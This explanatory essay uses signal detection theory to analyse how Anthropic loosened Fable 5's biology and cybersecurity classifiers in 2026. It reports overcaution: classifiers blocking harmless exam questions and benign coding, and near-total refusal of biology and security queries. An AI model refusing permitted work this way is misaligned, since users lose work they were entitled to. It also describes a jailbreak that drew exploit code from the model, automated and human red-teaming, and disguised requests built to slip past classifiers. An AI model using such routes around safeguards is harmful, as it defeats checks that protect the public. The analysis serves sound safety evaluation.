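Anthropic loosened Fable 5's classifiers in August and September 2026 and reported far fewer interruptions each time. A company can reduce interruptions by raising a threshold, by separating harmful from benign requests better, or by permitting things it used to block. For cybersecurity, there is evidence that the rules changed and some evidence of better separation. For biology, the rules clearly changed, but Anthropic has not published what share of harmful traffic the new classifier still catches.

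### From launch to Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned the classifiers conservatively to release the model quickly, and reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

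That average hid large differences between users. An early test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions. The classifiers blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but they blocked 32 of the 45 on school biology, college chemistry and college medicine. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8, the control, answered all 120.

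Anthropic's first revision increased false alarms. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for more than two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

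In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology the classifier should flag and described the benign uses in detail. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks (requests handed to the weaker model, by then Opus 5) fell by about 85% across its products.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the reduction for cybersecurity both as 60% fewer false positives and as around 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Interventions include correct flags as well as false alarms, so the two figures would match closely only if nearly all the flags were mistaken.

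### Three ways to get 85% fewer false alarms

Suppose a classifier has a d' of 3 and flags 10% of benign requests. Under the equal-variance model, it catches about 96% of harmful ones. The table shows two ways to cut its false alarms by 85%. All the numbers are hypothetical, and none describes Fable 5.

| Hypothetical classifier | d' | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3.0 | 10% | 96% |
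| After raising the threshold | 3.0 | 1.5% | 80% |
| After improving separation | 3.9 | 1.5% | 96% |

Benign users would notice no difference between the last two classifiers. But with the higher threshold, the share of harmful requests that get through rises from about 4% to 20%.

A company can also change what it counts as harmful. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 flags are for finding vulnerabilities in source code, 300 for routine programming and 100 for writing exploits. If the company permits vulnerability finding and retrains the classifier to allow it, flags fall by 60%, but the classifier still flags routine programming and exploit writing as often as before.

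After such a change, the measured detection rate depends on whether the tester uses the old labels or the new ones. If 40 of 100 test items labelled harmful under the old rules were requests to find vulnerabilities in source code, which the new rules allow, a classifier that followed the new rules perfectly would catch 60% of the harmful items under the old labels and 100% under the new ones.

To tell the explanations apart, a tester can sort requests by how the old and new rules treat them:

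| Change | Harmful under both rules | Benign under both rules | Newly permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold only | Fewer flags | Fewer flags | Fewer flags |
| Better separation under the old rules | At least as many flags | Fewer flags | Still flagged |
| New rules only | As many flags | About as many flags | Far fewer flags |

### Biology

Anthropic retrained the classifier in the August update, so the change went beyond a higher threshold. The early test suggests that raising the threshold alone would have worked poorly. The launch classifier blocked all 15 school biology questions but only 11 of 15 virology questions, so a threshold high enough to allow the giraffe question might well have allowed most of the virology questions too. This evidence is weak because a gap that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The virology questions were also harmless exam questions,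 so the test didn't measure how well the classifier detected harmful requests.

Much of the 85% probably came from a change in what the classifier was supposed to flag. Anthropic meant the launch classifier to block almost all biology, so the giraffe question was a false alarm only from the student's point of view. The new rules are meant to allow everyday health questions, coursework and more clinical work, while still covering virology, toxicology and molecular design.

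The new task is also harder. Recognising a biology question is easy, but telling a doctor's question about a virus from a researcher's can be difficult. The retrained classifier might therefore have a lower d' on its new task than the old classifier had on its own, and still serve users much better.

Anthropic describes the retrained classifier as better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which could serve either good or harmful ends. If so, its scores separate the two groups better. The company also checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but that description would fit a detection rate of 80% about as well as one of 96%.

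If the mix of requests stayed the same and the new classifier still caught all the harmful and dual-use requests that the old one caught, the 85% figure implies that those requests made up at most 15% of the original fallbacks. The rest would have been for biology that Anthropic was willing to allow two months later. If the new classifier caught fewer of the harmful and dual-use requests, their share could have been larger.

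### Cybersecurity

The rules for cybersecurity changed explicitly. In July, Anthropic had sorted uses into four groups:

- **Prohibited:** ransomware, other malware and sabotage.
- **High-risk dual use:** penetration testing, writing exploits and finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find.
- **Low-risk dual use:** finding vulnerabilities that other tools could already find, and scanning public systems.
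- **Benign:** secure coding, debugging and fixing known flaws.

Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block everything in the first two groups. They also blocked a large fraction of the third as a "safety margin", so that fewer high-risk requests got through. Any flags in the benign group were mistakes that the company accepted for the same reason.

Fable 5.1 instead lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, however hard they are to find, but blocks them from searching compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The company says this change accounts for part of the 60% but doesn't say how much.

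Anthropic measured the 60% reduction against "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably included the stricter July classifier, so the reduction since launch may be smaller. If the launch classifiers had interrupted 100 sessions and the July one had raised this to 150, a 60% cut would leave 60 interruptions, only 40% below the launch figure.

There is better evidence that something besides the rules improved. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), researchers sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. Secure coding and patching were already in the benign group in July, so relabelling them can't explain the improvement.

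The new rules may still have improved separation indirectly. Fixing a flaw in source code looks a lot like searching for one, so once the classifier no longer has to flag searches, fixes look less like anything forbidden. The harmful class would then be easier to distinguish, even if the classifier is no better at reading code.

A higher threshold could also have reduced these blocks, but it would have caught fewer harmful requests. On a test covering every harmful category, Fable 5.1's classifiers scored at or near the maximum, but a test this easy can miss a real drop in detection. In the hypothetical example, if blatant requests have a mean score of 5, raising the threshold lowers their detection rate only from 99.99% to 99.8%, while the rate for disguised requests, which have a mean of 3, falls from 96% to 80%.

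Anthropic also ran a harder test, in which an automated attacker tries to get the model to carry out tasks like encrypting a victim's files. The attacker can make 400 calls to the model, learns when a classifier has blocked it, and can go back to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. If Anthropic had only raised the threshold, Fable 5.1 should have been easier to break. However, the underlying model also changed, so the result can't be attributed to the classifiers alone, and eight runs per model could be too few to reveal a modest drop in detection.

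Outside testers also found the safeguards hard to bypass. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a working end-to-end exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Gray Swan's automated attacker extracted useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. These results suggest that detection is high now, but without matching figures for Fable 5, they can't show whether it changed.

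The cybersecurity update probably combined new rules with somewhat better separation of harmful and benign scores. The evidence for better separation is that false alarms became less common on work that was always benign, while resistance to attack stayed about the same.

### Which figures would settle it?

Anthropic could settle the question by running the old and new classifiers on the same requests, labelled under both sets of rules. It would raise the old classifier's threshold until that classifier flagged no more of the requests that are benign under both sets than the new one does. The most useful figure would then be the share of requests harmful under both sets that each classifier catches. In the hypothetical case, the old classifier would catch 80% and the new one 96%, and better separation would account for the 16-point gap.

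The harmful items would have to include disguised requests and attempted jailbreaks, so that neither classifier catches close to 100% of them. With 100 such items, the test would usually distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 96%. Detecting a drop from 96% to 94% would take around 1,900 items per classifier if the two classifiers were tested on different items.

Anthropic would also need to report how many of the flags it eliminated were for newly permitted requests. If nearly all were, the update was mainly a policy change. It could still be a good decision, but that would depend on whether the newly permitted work helps defenders more than attackers, which an ROC curve doesn't measure.

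### Why a fallback justifies a lower threshold

Anthropic defended its cautious launch partly by arguing that an answer from Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". If so, false alarms do less harm, which justifies a lower threshold.

In the earlier worked example, where a miss was 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the best threshold flagged 1.2% of benign requests and caught 77% of harmful ones. If a fallback does a fifth as much damage as a refusal, a miss becomes 500 times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold then falls by 0.54 standard deviations, flagging 4.2% of benign requests and catching 90% of harmful ones.

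The best threshold also depends on how much harm the weaker model could do, because a fallback prevents only the harm Fable could have done beyond that. If the weaker model could do half as much harm as Fable, each correct flag would prevent only half the harm Fable could have done, and the best threshold would rise by 0.23 standard deviations. Replacing Opus 4.8 with the more capable Opus 5 for biology therefore made false alarms less disruptive for users, but may also have reduced the harm that correct flags prevent.

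Users objected that the false alarms were frequent and disruptive. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complaining that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, reported that asking it to write secure code triggered the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes sessions that stopped partway through a task. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, the founder Joseph Perla says his company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

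The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the launch on the grounds that being sent back to Opus 5% of the time is clearly better than using Opus all the time, which was users' realistic alternative. Anthropic similarly argues that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. This is a good argument for releasing the model, but the release did little for people whose work was mostly in the blocked fields. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

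Even when the fallback works, it can lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. They are the same model with different safeguards, so much of the gap probably comes from tasks that fell back to Opus. Long tasks also have more chances to trigger a flag. If each hour of work had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an eight-hour job would have a 34% chance of at least one.

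Some users got no fallback. In the early test of exam questions, which ran through Claude Code, a flag produced an error message about an apparent policy violation by the user. According to the test's write-up, one such error could halt a larger job involving several agents. For these users a false alarm was at least as bad as a refusal, so the fallback was no reason to set a low threshold for them. Wherever a flag stops the task, Anthropic could either make the fallback work or raise the threshold and accept more misses.

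## What overlap can neither a threshold nor training remove?

Retraining a classifier helps only if its input contains useful information that it does not yet use. Training cannot separate identical questions from a vaccine developer and a would-be attacker. This kind of overlap limits how high the ROC curve can go.

### The best possible ROC curve

A whole request has a likelihood ratio, just as a score does. It is the text's frequency among harmful requests divided by its frequency among benign ones. Suppose someone knew this ratio for every possible text and had to keep the false-alarm rate within a fixed limit. Flagging a text raises the false-alarm rate by its frequency among benign requests and the detection rate by its frequency among harmful ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore the increase in detection rate per unit increase in false-alarm rate.

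The best plan is to flag the texts with the highest ratios first and stop when the budget runs out. If always flagging the last text would exceed the budget, the system can flag it at random only some of the time. Any other plan with the same budget replaces some of these texts with others that have equal or lower ratios, so it can't detect more. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma applied to the input itself, and repeating the argument for every budget gives the best possible ROC curve.

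No processing of the same input can beat that curve. A classifier's score depends only on its input text, so a threshold on the score is another way of choosing which texts to flag. This also applies to probes, because the main model computes its activations from the text. A larger model may estimate the likelihood ratio better, but it can't extract information about the sender that isn't in the text.

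### Total variation distance

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two distributions are. Here, it is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the share of harmful requests that fall in the set and the share of benign requests that do. It is 0 if harmful and benign users send the same mixture of texts, and 1 if they never send the same text.

For the set of texts that a classifier flags, the difference is H − F, which is Youden's J. TV is therefore the highest J that any classifier could achieve with this input. The false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to F + (1 − H) = 1 − (H − F), so their smallest possible sum is 1 − TV.

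In the equal-variance model, J is highest at the midpoint between the two means, where H = Φ(d'/2) and F = 1 − Φ(d'/2). If the best possible score follows that model,

TV = 2Φ(d'/2) − 1.

For a d' of 3 this is 0.87, so the two error rates must add up to at least 13%. For a d' of 4 it is 0.95, and the minimum is about 5%.

### When harmful requests read like a specialist's

Suppose 30% of harmful requests read exactly like requests from legitimate specialists, such as virologists, and these specialists send 1% of benign traffic. The other 70% of harmful requests are unlike anything a benign user would send. The best possible classifier can flag that 70% with no false alarms.

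With a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, the reader can also flag a tenth of the specialists' requests, because those requests make up 1% of benign traffic. This catches a tenth of the disguised requests, or 3% of all harmful ones, so the highest possible detection rate is 73%.

| False-alarm budget | Best possible detection rate | Specialists' requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 73% | 10% |
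| 0.5% | 85% | 50% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% |

This problem would be easy to miss in the usual summary figures. The perfect reader's AUC is 0.9985 and the total variation distance is 0.99, because flagging everything that looks harmful or specialist catches all the harm at a 1% false-alarm rate. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, an equal-variance classifier with the same AUC would detect about 87% of the harm, well above what is possible here.

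If one request in 1,000 is harmful, specialists send about 33 legitimate requests for every disguised one. The system has no evidence to tell these requests apart. To minimize expected harm, it should block them all if a miss is more than about 33 times as bad as a false alarm, and otherwise allow them all. Anthropic's near-total block on biology at Fable 5's launch followed similar reasoning.

Some attackers may write like specialists because they are specialists. Anthropic cites the 2026 threat assessment in which the US Intelligence Community judged that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Scientists in those programmes wouldn't need to fake expertise. Attackers who learn to imitate legitimate users can also increase the overlap between harmful and benign requests, which lowers the ceiling on performance even if the classifier stays the same.

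### Wrong and contested labels

Labelling errors in the test set can put a second ceiling on a measured ROC curve. Suppose a perfect classifier scores every harmful item above every benign one. If 5% of the items labelled harmful are really benign, its measured detection rate can't exceed 95% at a threshold that lets every benign item through.

At strict thresholds, mislabelling harmful items as benign does much more damage than the reverse. Suppose 50 of 10,000 items labelled benign are really harmful, and a perfect classifier scores them like any other harmful items. With a 0.1% limit on false alarms, only ten of the 10,000 can be flagged, so the threshold must let 40 of the 50 harmful ones through. It then also lets through about 80% of all other harmful items. The classifier's measured detection rate is therefore about 20%, although its measured AUC is still 0.9975. Anyone who treats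 a sample of ordinary traffic as entirely benign runs this risk.

Reviewers can disagree about what counts as harmful without any of them making a mistake. Let q be the share of reviewers who would label an item harmful. Whatever verdict a classifier gives, the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer disagrees is at least the smaller of q and 1 − q. Two randomly chosen reviewers disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The smaller of q and 1 − q is between half of that probability and all of it, and this also holds for averages over many items. So if two reviewers disagree on 6% of items, even the best possible classifier will disagree with a single reviewer's labels on 3% to 6% of them.

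In a recent study by Zhang and colleagues, two of the researchers checked 300 of GPT-5.2's judgments of whether chatbot replies in ten languages were safe, and agreed with 93.2% to 96.6% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80 to 0.83. For three language models that judged another 9,450 replies, a version of kappa for more than two judges was 0.75.

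If we treat a person and GPT-5.2 as interchangeable reviewers, the lowest possible error rate on labels like these is between 1.7% and 6.8%. That would matter a great deal to anyone trying to measure a 0.1% false-alarm rate. But translation probably caused some of the disagreement, since the checkers used Google Translate for several languages and the average kappa in English was 0.96. Reviewers outside the project, however, might have agreed less than its own researchers did. These labels are for replies, and requests may be harder to label because reviewers have to guess what the sender wants.

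A tester can check whether errors come from the labels or the classifier by having several people independently relabel the items where the two disagree, without seeing the classifier's score or the original label. If they unanimously confirm the original labels, the classifier is probably weak. If they unanimously reverse them, the labels were wrong. If they split, the policy is probably unclear. The tester should also relabel a random sample of the items where the classifier and the label agree, because correcting labels only where they disagree can only make the classifier look better.

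Extra labels remove careless errors quickly. If each reviewer makes an independent mistake on 5% of items, the majority of five reviewers is wrong on about 0.1%. Extra labels help much less with contested items. If 60% of reviewers consider an item harmful, about a third of five-person panels will still label it benign. A much larger panel would nearly always label it harmful, but that would only hide the disagreement. The company has to decide what its policy is and write it more clearly.

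High agreement between reviewers doesn't show that the ceiling is high, though. In the dual-use example, every reviewer might label the disguised requests benign, so they would agree perfectly and still miss 30% of the harm. Measuring agreement can reveal a contested policy, but it can't show whether the text lacks the information needed to tell harmful requests from benign ones.

### Is the classifier near its ceiling?

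In some vision experiments, researchers can calculate how well anyone could possibly perform. Landy explains that they can work out how many photons a faint pattern and a plain grey field would each send to every receptor in the eye. From this they derive an "ideal observer", which makes the best possible use of the light, and compare people's performance with it. Nobody can do this for safety classifiers, because nobody knows how often vaccine developers and would-be attackers write each possible text.

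Developers therefore have to rely on indirect signs. One is that more training data stops helping. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of harmful items after training on 10,000 examples, 16% after 20,000 and 14% after 40,000, all at the same false-alarm rate. The improvement halves with each doubling of the data, so the miss rate seems to be approaching 12%.

However, 12% may be the limit only for this type of classifier and data. For example, Kale and Vishwanath's probes improved on familiar applications once boundary examples reduced their reliance on shortcuts. More of the standard data might not have had that effect.

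If larger models do no better than smaller ones, that also suggests a ceiling. But the next model might detect a pattern that all the earlier ones missed. In Kezins and colleagues' toxicity test, the performance of either the GPT-2 or the BERT classifier could have been mistaken for the limit if the researchers hadn't also tried Llama-3.1-8B, which did much better.

The strongest evidence that overlap can't be removed is that classifiers built by different methods miss the same items and combining their scores doesn't help. This isn't proof, because the classifiers may share training data, labels or a blind spot. For example, Schwarz's probes ranked requests better within matched pairs than across subjects, so a classifier that adjusted for the subject might have done better.

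A small test set can also make detection seem to have reached a ceiling. With 200 harmful items and a detection rate of 73%, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points, so a real improvement of three points could easily go unnoticed.

In all of these tests, a good result proves that the ceiling is at least that high, apart from sampling error, but a poor result doesn't prove that it is low. To prove overlap, a tester needs to find the same text among both harmful and benign requests. This may be possible for short questions, but long requests rarely match word for word. The tester could instead ask virologists to tell requests from known misuse cases apart from their colleagues' requests. If they did no better than chance, that would be strong evidence that the text lacks the necessary information, though a model might still notice a pattern that they missed.

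### Verified identity and account history

If the text doesn't contain the answer, information about the sender might. In the dual-use example, suppose a company verifies some of the specialists, and only 1% of disguised harmful requests come from verified accounts. The company lets verified specialists through and spends its whole 0.1% false-alarm budget on the others:

| Share of specialists' requests from verified accounts | Best possible detection rate | Verified specialists' requests flagged | Unverified specialists' requests flagged |
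|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | n/a | 10% |
| 80% | 85% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 0% | 100% |

In all three rows, the system flags a tenth of specialists' requests. Verification makes the system much better at catching harm but concentrates the false alarms on specialists who can't or don't get verified. With 90% verified, the remaining specialists can't use the system for their work.

The gain also depends on keeping attackers out of verified accounts. If 10% of disguised requests came from those accounts, detection in the last row would fall to 97%, and the missed requests would go to a model with weaker safeguards.

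Account history can help in the same way. A single question about a toxin may be ambiguous, but a year of ordinary pharmacology questions from the same account makes an innocent explanation more likely. Several requests also give the classifier several observations of the same person, which together can reveal a plan that no single request does. But the company has to keep and link people's conversations to use this evidence, and a new customer has no history.

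Anthropic and OpenAI both place fewer restrictions on some customers they have verified. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks applicants for proof of identity, a description of their security work and a commitment to certain security controls. Since October 2026 it has had three levels, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government together closely review every organisation that applies for the highest level.

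Through a separate programme developed with the US government, Anthropic lets life scientists use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. The model's other safeguards all stay in place. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use before allowing more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI gives unrestricted access for cybersecurity only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

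In signal detection terms, these programmes set a separate threshold for a group with a lower base rate of harm. In the earlier worked example, with a d' of 3, the best threshold caught 77% of harmful requests. If harm were 100 times rarer among verified users, their best threshold would be 1.5 standard deviations higher and would catch only 21%. This is reasonable if the estimate is right, because there would be few harmful requests to catch. If the vetting was poor, the company would miss most of the harm from verified users.

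### Privacy and exclusion

Verified customers give up some privacy. Data from Mythos models is kept for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The cybersecurity programme also requires human review of automated flags by default. A company testing its own defences may therefore have to let outsiders see its unfixed weaknesses.

Anthropic has developed an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers store the data on infrastructure they control and by default do any human review themselves. Some customers with an existing exemption can avoid data retention until this alternative is available. Customers' reviewers may understand the work better than Anthropic's would, but they may be less willing to report a colleague or be involved themselves.

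Verification excludes some legitimate users too. In Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so an independent penetration tester can't get Red Team Access. Anthropic may also reject organisations whose identity it can't confirm, or whose government might force them to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only certain US organisations could use it. OpenAI's life-science programme is for select institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can significantly hinder some legitimate researchers.

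Even people who qualify may have to wait. Anthropic aims to respond to cybersecurity applications within seven business days, which is too long for a company that applies only after discovering an attack.

A stolen account is more valuable when it has fewer restrictions. Axios reported that, in Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. Anthropic is requiring Defense Access customers to adopt phishing-resistant sign-in and stop using API keys by December 15, 2026. It can also narrow or withdraw anyone's access, though this can't undo help the model has already given.

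### Human review of uncertain requests

A human reviewer who reads only the text the classifier reads faces the same limit on how well harmful requests can be told apart from benign ones. Review raises that limit if the reviewer can find out more, for instance by asking about the project, checking an institution's records or looking at earlier requests.

Suppose a reviewer always finds the right answer, and we assign a loss of 1 to a wrongful refusal, 100 to a miss and 0.2 to a review. If P is the probability that a request is harmful, the expected loss is 100P for letting it through, 1 − P for refusing it and 0.2 for reviewing it. Review has the lowest expected loss when P is between 0.2% and 80%. In the dual-use example, with one harmful request in 1,000, about 2.9% of requests that look like a specialist's are harmful. The expected loss for one of these is 2.9 if it is let through, 0.97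 if it is refused and 0.2 if it is reviewed.

However, about 10,300 out of a million requests would need review. At five minutes each, this would take nearly 860 hours, and about 97% of those requests would be benign. Reviewers who see so few harmful requests may become less willing to reject any, like the factory inspectors late in their shift. Users would also have to wait for an answer and might have to explain confidential research to a stranger.

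Reviewing after the model has answered avoids the delay. It can still stop someone who needs the model's help over weeks or months to cause harm, because the company can close the account. But it can't prevent harm that requires only one answer.

### A different policy line

A company can also base its policy on a distinction that a classifier can detect in the text. Anthropic did this when it allowed Fable 5.1 to search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. A classifier can usually distinguish source code from a compiled program, even though it often can't detect whether the user is an attacker. But this policy still allows some attackers and blocks some defenders, because attackers can download open-source code as easily as defenders can, and a defender who has only the compiled version of an old program can't get Fable's help finding its vulnerabilities.

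Blocking a whole subject makes the classifier's task even easier, but nearly all the burden then falls on specialists in that subject. Even after the August update, Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their research.
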